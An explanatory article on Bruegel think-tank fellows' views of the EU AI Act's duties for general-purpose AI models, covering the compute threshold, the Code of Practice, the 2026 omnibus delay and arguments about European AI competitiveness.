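# Bruegel on the EU AI Act: foundation-model rules and European competitiveness

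## Bruegel and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI that companies offer in the EU, wherever they developed it, and places duties on finished products and the large models they are built on. As Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, the first draft dealt only with applications, and policymakers added rules for models after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

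"Foundation model" was the usual term in the 2023 debate for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The Act calls it a general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model.

Bruegel is an economic think tank in Brussels, founded in 2005. Since 2023 its fellows have debated what the Act should require of general-purpose models and how those requirements will affect European firms. The effect on firms is a pressing question because Europe started behind. When the final text was ready in March 2024, Bruegel fellow Martens (2024) noted in *The European Union AI Act* that the EU was not home to any very large AI model.

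### Who writes for Bruegel and who pays for it

Bruegel has no position on the AI Act. In its brochure for prospective members, Bruegel (2025) states that it "takes no institutional standpoint" and that each publication carries the views of its authors. Three people wrote most of the relevant work, and they disagree with one another. J. Scott Marcus wrote in 2023 about how the draft Act should treat foundation models. Bertin Martens, a former Commission economist, has written on the Act as a whole and on the competition and copyright questions around it. Mario Mariniello, a non-resident fellow, works on digital and competition policy.

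Technology companies help fund Bruegel. Its May 2025 membership list has 19 states (18 EU countries and the United Kingdom), a group of central banks and other institutions, and 48 companies. The companies include Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of which build GPAI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are not on the list. States supplied about 31% of Bruegel's funding, corporate members about 30% and institutional members about 9%. The rest came from other revenue, such as research projects.

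According to Bruegel's *Transparency* page, every corporate member pays the same €50,000 a year, and no single member provides more than 5% of the budget. At that rate, seven technology companies would together pay €350,000, a little over 4% of total funding, and losing any one of them would do little financial damage.

Besides funding Bruegel, members elect its board every three years and help shape its research agenda, but research and publication stay independent of them. A member can therefore influence which subjects Bruegel studies more easily than what a fellow concludes. Fellows declare their outside interests each year on their public profile pages.

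In Bruegel's *Review Task Force Report 2025* (2025), a committee found that research independence had held, but called it "a point of vigilance". Revenue had grown by about 23% between 2022 and 2024, mainly from private contributors. The committee also rated the work on digital regulation, including the AI Act, as of particularly high quality. Bruegel's members appoint the committee, so its review is less independent than an outside audit. It is sensible to judge each paper by its argument, bearing in mind that some of the firms discussed are paying members.

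### Risk categories, and why a general-purpose model fits them badly

The Act is at bottom a product safety law. It sorts AI systems by the risk of what people use them for, and Martens describes four levels:

- **Minimal risk.** Most applications fall here, and the Act leaves them alone.
- **Limited risk.** Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated media must carry a mark.
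- **High risk.** These are systems in areas such as education, employment and public services. Most of the Act's text concerns them, with requirements that a provider must meet before it sells the system.
- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices, social scoring among them, with some exceptions for certain biometric uses.

Setting rules according to a product's use works when the product has one purpose. A regulator can look at software that ranks job applicants, ask what happens when it ranks them wrongly, and write requirements to match. A large language model has no single purpose. The same model may rank applicants in one product, plan holidays in another and write code in a third, and its developer may never hear of most of these uses. Nobody can list the risks in advance, because they depend on what other firms build with the model.

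The Act dealt with this by setting separate duties for the model, on top of those for the system. Throughout the law, the model is the trained network and the system is the product around it. The company that develops either one and puts it on the market is its "provider", and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer". If a recruitment firm builds a ranking tool on another company's model, the firm has to meet the high-risk rules for the tool, and the model's developer has to meet the GPAI rules.

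Martens doubted that the Act's mixture of product safety and fundamental rights would work for AI models, citing the similar view of Kai Zenner, who helped shape the Act in the European Parliament. Martens gave the example of a travel website that plugs in another company's AI application, and asked whether the deployer is the website or the application's maker. There may be several such layers, and he thought the Act left the question to later guidelines.

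### What the providers of models must do

All GPAI providers must document their models and give information about them to the authorities and to the firms that build on them. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act adds stricter duties for GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on the threshold in December 2023, in closed talks known as a trilogue.

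The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names five such harms: accidents or attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; AI that escapes human control; cyberattacks; manipulation of people; and damage to fundamental rights.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements. A provider need not prepare the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced) and information on its architecture and use. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model counts as a systemic risk.

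| Duty | GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
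| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means attacking one's own model on purpose, to find out how others could make it misbehave.

Martens's 2024 summary needs correcting on two points. He wrote that the Act frees open developers from testing and passes that responsibility to those who adapt or deploy their models. But no GPAI provider below the systemic-risk threshold, open or closed, has to run the evaluations, and open developers are only spared paperwork. His underlying worry still holds, because it is harder to trace who is responsible when many firms modify the same open model. He also wrote that no model then available reached the threshold, but his own endnote put OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 2×10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Meta's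 Llama 2, at 8×10^23, was at less than a tenth of it. On those estimates, at least one model probably met the threshold for the strict tier before the Act became law.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires model evaluation but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every GPAI provider, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western laboratories signed it and that Meta refused.

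The Code is voluntary and has modest legal weight. Providers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties, provided the Commission has assessed it as adequate. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Firms gain that presumption, which means that authorities assume they comply, by following an official European technical standard. Signing the Code therefore does not guarantee that a firm will be found compliant. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, still have every duty in the table and must prove compliance another way.

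### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates of several of them. The amending law is officially titled the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The plainer name "AI omnibus" distinguishes it from the digital omnibus, a separate proposal on data law. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force three days later.

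Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendment.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices apply |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice for GPAI models appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI providers apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the GPAI duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes apply |
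| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI that produces sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to systems in listed areas such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI inside regulated products |

The GPAI duties were binding for their first year, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies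 once turnover exceeds €500 million, so the biggest developers could be fined billions of euros.

It is less clear whether the Office has the staff to use these powers. In 2024, Martens expected it to have limited resources and to need time to get up to speed, and Bertuzzi still described the EU's resources as limited when enforcement began. The omnibus now requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but it provides no money and leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, which has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from firms that build on other companies' models.

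The delay applies to high-risk systems. Duties for the listed areas were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply 16 months later, while duties for AI inside regulated products are delayed by a year. Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance and many of the national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised costs.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to a later Commission decision that the standards were available, with final deadlines six and twelve months after that decision. Parliament and Council both preferred fixed dates. The fixed dates remove one kind of regulatory uncertainty by telling firms when the duties will start, but they don't make the standards available any sooner.

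The 16-month delay will also let more high-risk systems avoid the new duties even after they take effect. A system is exempt if a single unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before then, and it stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

For GPAI models the omnibus changed little. Within the Act's chapter on them it rewrote one paragraph, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and the duties in the first table stand as they were. Two changes elsewhere in the Act do reach the developers of models:

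- The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group. National authorities keep some fields, including products under EU safety law and law enforcement.
- A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get, and a breach can now bring a fine.

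As a result, the law is lopsided at the end of 2026. A regulator can already fine the developer of a large model, while a firm that uses the same model to rank job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it. Martens and Mariniello have both criticised the omnibus, on different grounds.

### The Bruegel papers in order of date

- **July 2023:** Marcus, on adapting the draft Act to generative AI
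- **7 March 2024:** Martens, on the final text of the Act
- **October 2024:** Martens, on a European AI strategy below the technology frontier, that is, with models less capable than the best of the day
- **2025:** Mariniello, on efficiency and distribution as goals of EU technology rules
- **November 2025 to early 2026:** Martens and Mariniello, separately, on the omnibus

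## Stricter duties for the largest models: the proposal, the 2023 deal and the assessment

By July 2023 Parliament had settled its position on the draft Act and begun negotiating with the Council. That month Marcus (2023), in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, called the draft "a poor fit" for foundation models because it sorted AI by intended use. Marcus added that these models learn patterns from huge amounts of unlabelled data without human supervision, and can gain abilities their developers never planned.

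### What Marcus proposed

Parliament wanted every provider of a foundation model to do three things:

- **Identify risks.** The provider would have to look for reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them, with help from independent experts. Marcus's example was GPT-4. OpenAI knew that its training data had language biases, because over 60% of websites are in English, and could expect some inaccurate or discriminatory answers as a result.
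- **Test the model.** It would have to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand its workings), safety and cybersecurity.
- **Document it.** Firms that build on a model need to know what they are adapting, partly so that they can meet their own legal duties.

Marcus welcomed these duties but thought they lacked detail, which would leave much to later standards and Commission guidelines. He also thought applying them in full to everyone would hold back innovation and entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other companies might struggle to catch up with those three even without new rules.

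He therefore proposed applying the full requirements only to "systemic foundation models". He modelled this on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which keeps its strictest duties for very large platforms and search engines. Marcus argued that developers of systemic models tend to be larger and can better afford to comply, and that a small firm with few customers can do far less damage when something goes wrong.

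These reasons call for different measurements, because ability to pay depends on the company, while the scale of harm depends on how many people use the model and what for. Marcus suggested indicators of both. Before release, a regulator can look at the training data, computing power and money invested, which he thought would "presumably correlate somewhat" with a model's later importance. It might also consider how far the developer lets outsiders check the model. After release, it can look at downloads, revenue and use in other firms' services. The Commission could add models to the list or remove them as the market changed.

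Marcus wanted all providers, including smaller developers, to identify risks, test their models and provide documentation, because smaller developers' models can also end up inside high-risk products. Testing and verification would be less intensive for models that were not systemic.

EU copyright law already has an exception for text and data mining, but he thought it had not settled whether developers could train on protected works. He also wanted the Act to amend the Copyright Directive to say what was allowed and when royalties were due. He left open whether outside experts should audit the most capable models before release. Such experts are scarce, so he suggested mandatory incident reporting for systemic models as a possible alternative. He said developers of those models should also invest heavily in safety and security, and guard against people offering bribes for access.

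### How competitive the market was

On competition, Marcus referred readers to a Bruegel working paper that was more optimistic than he was. In *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models*, Carugati (2023) looked at the language model, data and computing power a developer needs, and judged that new firms faced low or surmountable barriers. His best example was Koala, a chat model that researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA (training it further on a smaller dataset). The work took six hours and cost less than $100, and Koala performed about as well as some closed models trained on much more data.

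Koala shows that adapting someone else's model can be very cheap, but its cost is little guide to the cost of building LLaMA. Carugati's table lists LLaMA as available for non-commercial use only, so a start-up could not simply have sold the adapted model. His figures also suggest that the hardware and cloud markets are concentrated. Nvidia had 82% of the market for separate graphics processors in 2022, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65% of the cloud market in early 2023.

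Carugati did expect problems later, when a dominant firm might favour its own AI services, refuse rivals access to its model or lock customers into its cloud. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings working paper, went further and found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

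Carugati's main warning to lawmakers was that undue restrictions on open-source models would deter open development and favour closed models. Like Marcus, he did not estimate the cost of compliance, so in 2023 it was a guess how much new duties would favour some developers over others.

### The negotiations of late 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models and an end to exemptions for open-source ones. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, France and Germany were among the governments that objected. They wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk and not to regulate the underlying models.

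On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of legal rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that developers would publish technical data sheets covering a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

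The three governments argued that risk comes from how AI is used, not from the technology itself. Marcus also thought that a model's risks depend on its uses, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that a model's developer should have to meet minimum standards because so many products rely on that one model.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an earlier plan would have bound only the major providers, mainly American ones. The governments also feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. This worry counts against any system of tiers, since lighter rules save a small firm money but may also make its product look less safe. Marcus's version partly meets the objection, because it would still have required smaller developers to test their models.

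Parliament largely got the binding rules it wanted in the law. During a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, negotiators provisionally agreed on an approach close to a Commission compromise, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. All models would have basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Higher-risk models would also need evaluation, monitoring of systemic risks, cybersecurity measures and a report on energy use. Codes would supplement these rules rather than replace them. Negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, whether to regulate model developers at all was among the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks.

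### The deal beside the proposal

| | Marcus, July 2023 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Systemic foundation models | GPAI models with systemic risk |
| How to identify them | Several signs, including computing power, investment, openness and downloads | A presumption above 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision |
| Changes to the list | The Commission adds and removes models | The Commission can designate models, and providers can contest the presumption |
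| Duties for other models | Identify risks, test and document, with less rigour | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but no testing |
| Open-source models | Openness to outside checks may affect classification | No documentation duty below the strict tier |
| Copyright | Amend the Copyright Directive and clarify royalties | A copyright policy and a training summary, with the directive unchanged |
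| Incidents | Mandatory reporting for systemic models | Mandatory reporting for systemic-risk models |
| Security | Heavy investment, including protection against bribery | Cybersecurity protection for systemic-risk models |

The Act's basic design is the same as the one Marcus proposed. The biggest difference is in the lower tier, where the Act requires less than he did. Developers below the threshold must complete paperwork but need not test their models or assess the risks. On copyright, developers must disclose more, but they did not get the clear rule he wanted on what they may use.

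The duty to report incidents is already important. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that incidents at AI laboratories were the first test of enforcement.

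The resemblance does not prove that Marcus influenced the deal. He took the idea of tiers from the Digital Services Act, and some of his criteria from researchers at Stanford and from Kai Zenner, whom he thanked for extensive feedback. Zenner headed the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and lists the AI Act among his main files in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*. Ideas could as easily have passed from Parliament to Marcus as the other way round. The press accounts credit the compromise to Spain and the Commission.

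Bruegel's fellows appear to have published nothing on the tiers during the talks. In December, Carugati (2023) wrote about merger control and antitrust law in *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI*. Others reacted to the agreement within days. On 10 December the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called it "extremely important" but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source. Bruegel's first full assessment seems to be the one Martens published on 7 March 2024, the day after he discussed the Act on the think tank's podcast (The Sound of Economics, *The complexities of AI regulation*, 2024).

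### Martens's assessment of March 2024

Martens thought the Act could encourage trustworthy AI or smother innovation, depending on the more than a dozen guidelines and further legal acts that the Commission and its AI Office still had to write. He also had several doubts about the tiers.

He pointed out that smaller models are not necessarily less risky. They can be just as versatile as large ones, and they usually give less accurate answers unless users supply extra guidance or data. This qualifies Marcus's argument about the scale of harm, because total harm depends on both how often a model goes wrong and how many people rely on it.

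Martens thought people could more easily get around the guardrails that developers build into open models to prevent harmful answers. This is more serious because responsibility is hard to trace once other firms have modified a model. But he also thought openness helps small AI firms without an established business find customers.

Martens's broadest objection was that the tiers classify models one at a time. By 2024 developers were connecting models to plugins, apps and online platforms, and he argued that systemic risk could only be judged across the whole combination. His question about who counts as the "deployer" on a travel website relates to the same problem. If several firms each control part of a service, a strict duty on the model's developer covers only some of the ways the service can go wrong.

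Martens also considered how the rules would affect European competitiveness. Strict duties begin at the threshold, so a small developer that cannot afford them has a reason to stay below it. He feared that this would entrench such firms in a niche for smaller models, "far away from the technology frontier". He allowed that other countries might adopt similar rules, which would remove the disadvantage, and that European approval might make a model more attractive to buyers.

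The one available European example does not fit the fear very well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1×10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Mistral launched that model shortly before Martens wrote, alongside the Microsoft partnership he discussed. Epoch's estimate for its successor, Mistral Large 2, is 2.1×10^25. Both estimates are rough, and Mistral Large could easily have been below the threshold. If they are about right, a French start-up crossed the threshold and then used almost twice as much compute to train the next version.

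That is still weak evidence against Martens, because Mistral built both models before the GPAI duties applied in August 2025. They show that a European firm could reach this scale, but not that it would do so under the strict rules. Money may also matter more than the threshold. Martens put the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a start-up without that much could not reach the frontier under any rules.

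Martens was also wrong that no available model reached the threshold, since he put GPT-4 at twice that level in his own endnote. Epoch AI also puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5×10^25. The strict tier was therefore set to cover some of the leading models of the day as well as future ones.

### Whether training compute is a fair measure of risk

Training compute has a practical advantage over most other measures because a developer knows it before release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it "a useful proxy" for capabilities, since models with more training compute tend to score better on standard tests.

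The relationship between training compute and test scores is loose, though. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of models for which the figure was known, using only their test scores, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9×10^24 operations, below the threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5×10^25, above it.

This problem grows as training methods improve, because developers get more ability out of the same number of operations and more capable models can stay under a fixed limit. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also gain ability from extra computing while they answer a question, but the threshold counts only the computing used in training.

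A specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. ESM3, a protein model, was trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place ESM3 in the strict tier, because the Act lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

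Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for such decisions. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of them is tied to compute. Others include the number of business customers and registered users, which are similar to the signs Marcus wanted regulators to watch after release. But the Commission has to apply these criteria model by model, while the compute presumption applies automatically. Because the AI Office is small, the automatic test will probably decide most cases.

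The threshold can also cover too many models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard rises every year while the threshold stays fixed at 10^25 operations. Grok-3, released by the American company xAI in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations, 46 times the threshold. A new model at 10^25 is now far behind the most advanced models, but the law still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider has to argue otherwise.

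High compute also does not always mean that the developer is very rich. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that it used 3.6 times the threshold. A well-funded start-up can spend that much, which weakens Marcus's argument that developers of systemic models will be able to pay. Compute is a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but it is a poor final measure of risk, so the law works best if the Commission is willing to use its other criteria.

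### Which models the threshold catches

The Commission does not appear to have published a list of models in the strict tier. The best substitute is a count by Epoch AI, which had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025. American companies made 26 of them, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and the Saudi company Aramco one. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

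| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 8×10^23 | 0.08 |
| ESM3 | 10^24 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9×10^24 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1×10^25 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5×10^25 | 5 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6×10^26 | 46 |

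The Llama 2 figure comes from Martens, the ESM3 figure from the paper on that model and the rest from Epoch. A company has duties under the Act for a model over the threshold only if it offers that model in the EU. The count stops in mid-2025, so it is certainly too low for the end of 2026.

Martens predicted that the threshold might eventually capture all new large models, and the forecasts support him. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even ten times the threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

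The AI Office will have to supervise far more models than negotiators had in mind in 2023, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold. A higher threshold would spare developers who are no longer near the frontier, including some European ones, from the stricter duties. It would also exclude more models like Qwen-2.5 from the automatic test, so the Commission would have to find the risky ones itself.

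## Bertin Martens's case for a pro-innovation AI Act

In March 2024 Martens feared that the Act's strict tier would confine small European developers to a niche for smaller models. By October he was recommending that niche, arguing in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (Martens, 2024) that Europe should stop trying to match the most capable American models and instead build smaller, derived and specialised ones. The two positions are compatible because he had by then concluded that cost would keep nearly all European firms away from the frontier under any rules.

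### Why subsidised computers would not close the gap

In January 2024 the Commission proposed opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. The network, EuroHPC, had nine machines and a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. That September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, proposed €100 billion for AI infrastructure in a report on European competitiveness.

Martens thought both plans treated one part of the problem as the whole. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a developer needs a huge market to recover the money. Microsoft can put AI into its office software, Google into search and Meta into advertising, but no European company has an outlet of that size. Europe also lacks very large ("hyperscale") cloud companies and has too little private equity and venture capital. Investors put more than $35 billion into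 AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, and the EU attracted 6% of it.

Even if a subsidy paid for the chips, a start-up that trained its model on a public supercomputer would still have to go to an American company to reach users. Three months earlier, in Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), Martens had described deals in which a start-up gives a large technology company access to its model in return for computing power and customers, while the two firms' models go on competing. He saw training cost as the main barrier to entry and thought competition authorities were focusing too much on the deals. He would let a deal stand unless it contained exclusivity clauses that distorted competition.

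He also doubted that the supercomputers suited the job. They were designed for scientific research and had at most a few thousand of the graphics processors that AI training needs. The amended EuroHPC rules did not say how the network would ration or price its capacity, or whether a start-up could keep using it to serve customers after training.

Later investment figures fit this account. According to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion in American ones. Europe therefore has some capital for AI, but almost half of this money went to the United States. More capital would probably not help European start-ups much if they still lacked access to a large market.

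### What catching up would cost

Martens supported the argument with two rough calculations. Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly held 600,000 Nvidia chips at more than $30,000 each, or $18 billion for the chips alone, more than twice the EuroHPC budget. Nine such centres, one for each supercomputer, would need $162 billion of chips. He counted this as a yearly cost because he expected new chips to be obsolete within a year.

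The scale is more reliable than the exact figure. In July, citing the same Reuters report about Meta, he had given 350,000 processors and a cost of just over $10 billion. Nine centres of that size would cost about $95 billion. The yearly figure also depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they lasted three years, $162 billion would become $54 billion a year. The calculation shows that Europe could not afford nine copies of Meta's centre, but the chips for a single one would have fitted easily within Draghi's €100 billion.

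His second calculation asks how large an economy must be to justify investing €1 trillion a year in AI:

1. Digital companies make up 10% of GDP and invest the €1 trillion.
2. Productivity in the other 90% of the economy rises by 3%, which adds 2.7% to total GDP.
3. The digital companies capture half of that gain, or 1.35% of GDP.
4. To get €1 trillion back, they need a GDP of €1 trillion ÷ 0.0135, or about €74 trillion.

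Martens writes €72 trillion, a small error that does not affect his conclusion that frontier AI needs the combined economies of the EU, the United States and the other advanced countries.

The assumptions affect the result much more than the slip does. If the investing companies captured only a quarter of the gain, the answer would double to €148 trillion. If the gain from one year's investment lasted two years, it would halve to €37 trillion. The 3% is also an assumption, but the calculation still shows why he opposed splitting the American and European markets. A separate European frontier industry would need a lasting subsidy, which he called "the price for geopolitical independence".

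### Growth below the frontier

Martens expected most productivity growth to come from ordinary businesses adopting AI, which takes time and rarely requires the newest model. A manufacturer can adapt an existing model with its own data for logistics or marketing, at far lower cost than training a new one. Developers were already releasing more than a dozen derived models an hour in 2024, so he saw no case for subsidising this work.

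Other research supports his emphasis on adoption. Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), drawing on a European Investment Bank report, judged Europe well placed to gain productivity as AI spreads, because of its industrial base and growing number of digital firms. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) also promotes adoption and counts small specialised models among the technologies that could raise productivity.

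But "below the frontier" can mean building a European product on an American frontier model or using a less capable model throughout. On the second option, Martens had noted in July 2024 that open models performed somewhat worse than the best closed ones and that applications built on them would be worse too. The first option avoids this problem but leaves European firms dependent on American suppliers. Martens accepted some dependence, since many models were at least partly open.

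### How DeepSeek changed the costs

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model, and technology shares fell sharply. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, Martens (2025) attributed the low cost to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". DeepSeek used several large models to produce 800,000 questions, each with the reasoning that led to the right answer, then fine-tuned R1 on them. Another team soon fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples in seven hours.

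R1's headline cost excluded pre-training, the expensive first stage of training, for its underlying models. Martens cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that DeepSeek had cut training costs eightfold but trailed the best models in performance by a factor of two. That leaves a fourfold efficiency gain, which Martens considered in line with the existing trend.

Developers who built on existing models could now spend less before release, while users paid more for the computing behind each answer, because reasoning models do more computation before producing one. This helped Martens's case, since small European firms could enter the market more cheaply. It also showed how much those firms depended on others, because a student model must be trained using a large teacher model.

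It also changed Martens's view of infrastructure. He expected cheaper models to attract so many more users that total demand for computing would grow, and he favoured building capacity in Europe to run models close to their users. He still thought training large European models was risky because price competition was squeezing profits.

### From an open question to "excessive precaution"

In March 2024 Martens treated the Act's effect on innovation as unknown. In July he wrote that compliance costs were "potentially high" and might raise the barrier to entry for start-ups. By October he called them high without qualification and wanted the AI Office to apply the Act with a "razor-sharp focus" on innovation. That meant keeping compliance costs low, shortening the period of regulatory uncertainty and weighing copyright and privacy against the benefits of AI services. He did not quantify the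 costs in any of these papers.

In *A planned code of practice*, Martens (2025) criticised the third draft of the Code of Practice only for its copyright measures. He estimated that copyright holders had withdrawn 25–30% of online content from AI training, and argued that start-ups could not afford to license it. After the final Code appeared, he called compliance with its transparency and safety parts "easy" in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (Martens, 2025). He wrote that frontier models could fill in the forms and run regular safety checks themselves, so the Code would cost developers no more than they were already spending.

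If Martens was right in September 2025, the cost of the safety duties is a weak reason for a company to stay below the systemic-risk threshold. He may have underestimated the work, since a model that can run a test can't necessarily assess the test's quality. But his view of these duties does not support the stronger language he used three months later.

In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, published in December, Martens (2025) responded to the Commission's proposal to amend the Act. He accepted that delaying the high-risk duties would allow time to write technical standards, but objected that the AI omnibus would add still more guidance to about two dozen implementing acts and guidelines. He argued that these would take years to write, by which time the technology would have moved on. The industry groups drafting them were not always representative, he added, and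 the results would become legal standards in practice without lawmakers' control. He concluded that "excessive precaution should be abandoned" and that developers should have more room to experiment.

Martens expected the omnibus to need at least a year to pass, but Parliament and Council signed it less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The Code of Practice had also appeared within a year of the Act's entry into force. His worry about delay fits the high-risk duties better, where missing standards forced a postponement.

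Martens's calls for less uncertainty and fewer guidelines are also in tension. If the duties stay in the law, removing the guidance leaves firms to guess what the duties mean. Martens had observed in September that the Code's vague wording reassured developers because it left the AI Office room for interpretation. Vague rules may cost firms little to follow under a lenient regulator, but they give investors little protection if the regulator becomes stricter.

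Martens also wrote that the Act did not cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and he took this as another sign that it was out of date. His claim is too strong, because although the Act has no separate rules for agents, its systemic-risk duties cover the most capable models behind them.

### Evidence from privacy and copyright law

Martens's best evidence that regulation reduces investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In October 2024 he concluded from four studies that the GDPR had reduced investment in online consumer services in the EU. Jia, Jin and Wagman examined its short-run effects on venture investment in technology, and Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver studied the economics of online privacy regulation. Demirer and colleagues studied how privacy law affects firms' production, and Peukert and colleagues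 looked at its wider effects on how firms manage data. In December 2025 Martens also cited a review by Johnson as evidence that the law had raised prices and concentrated user data in the largest companies.

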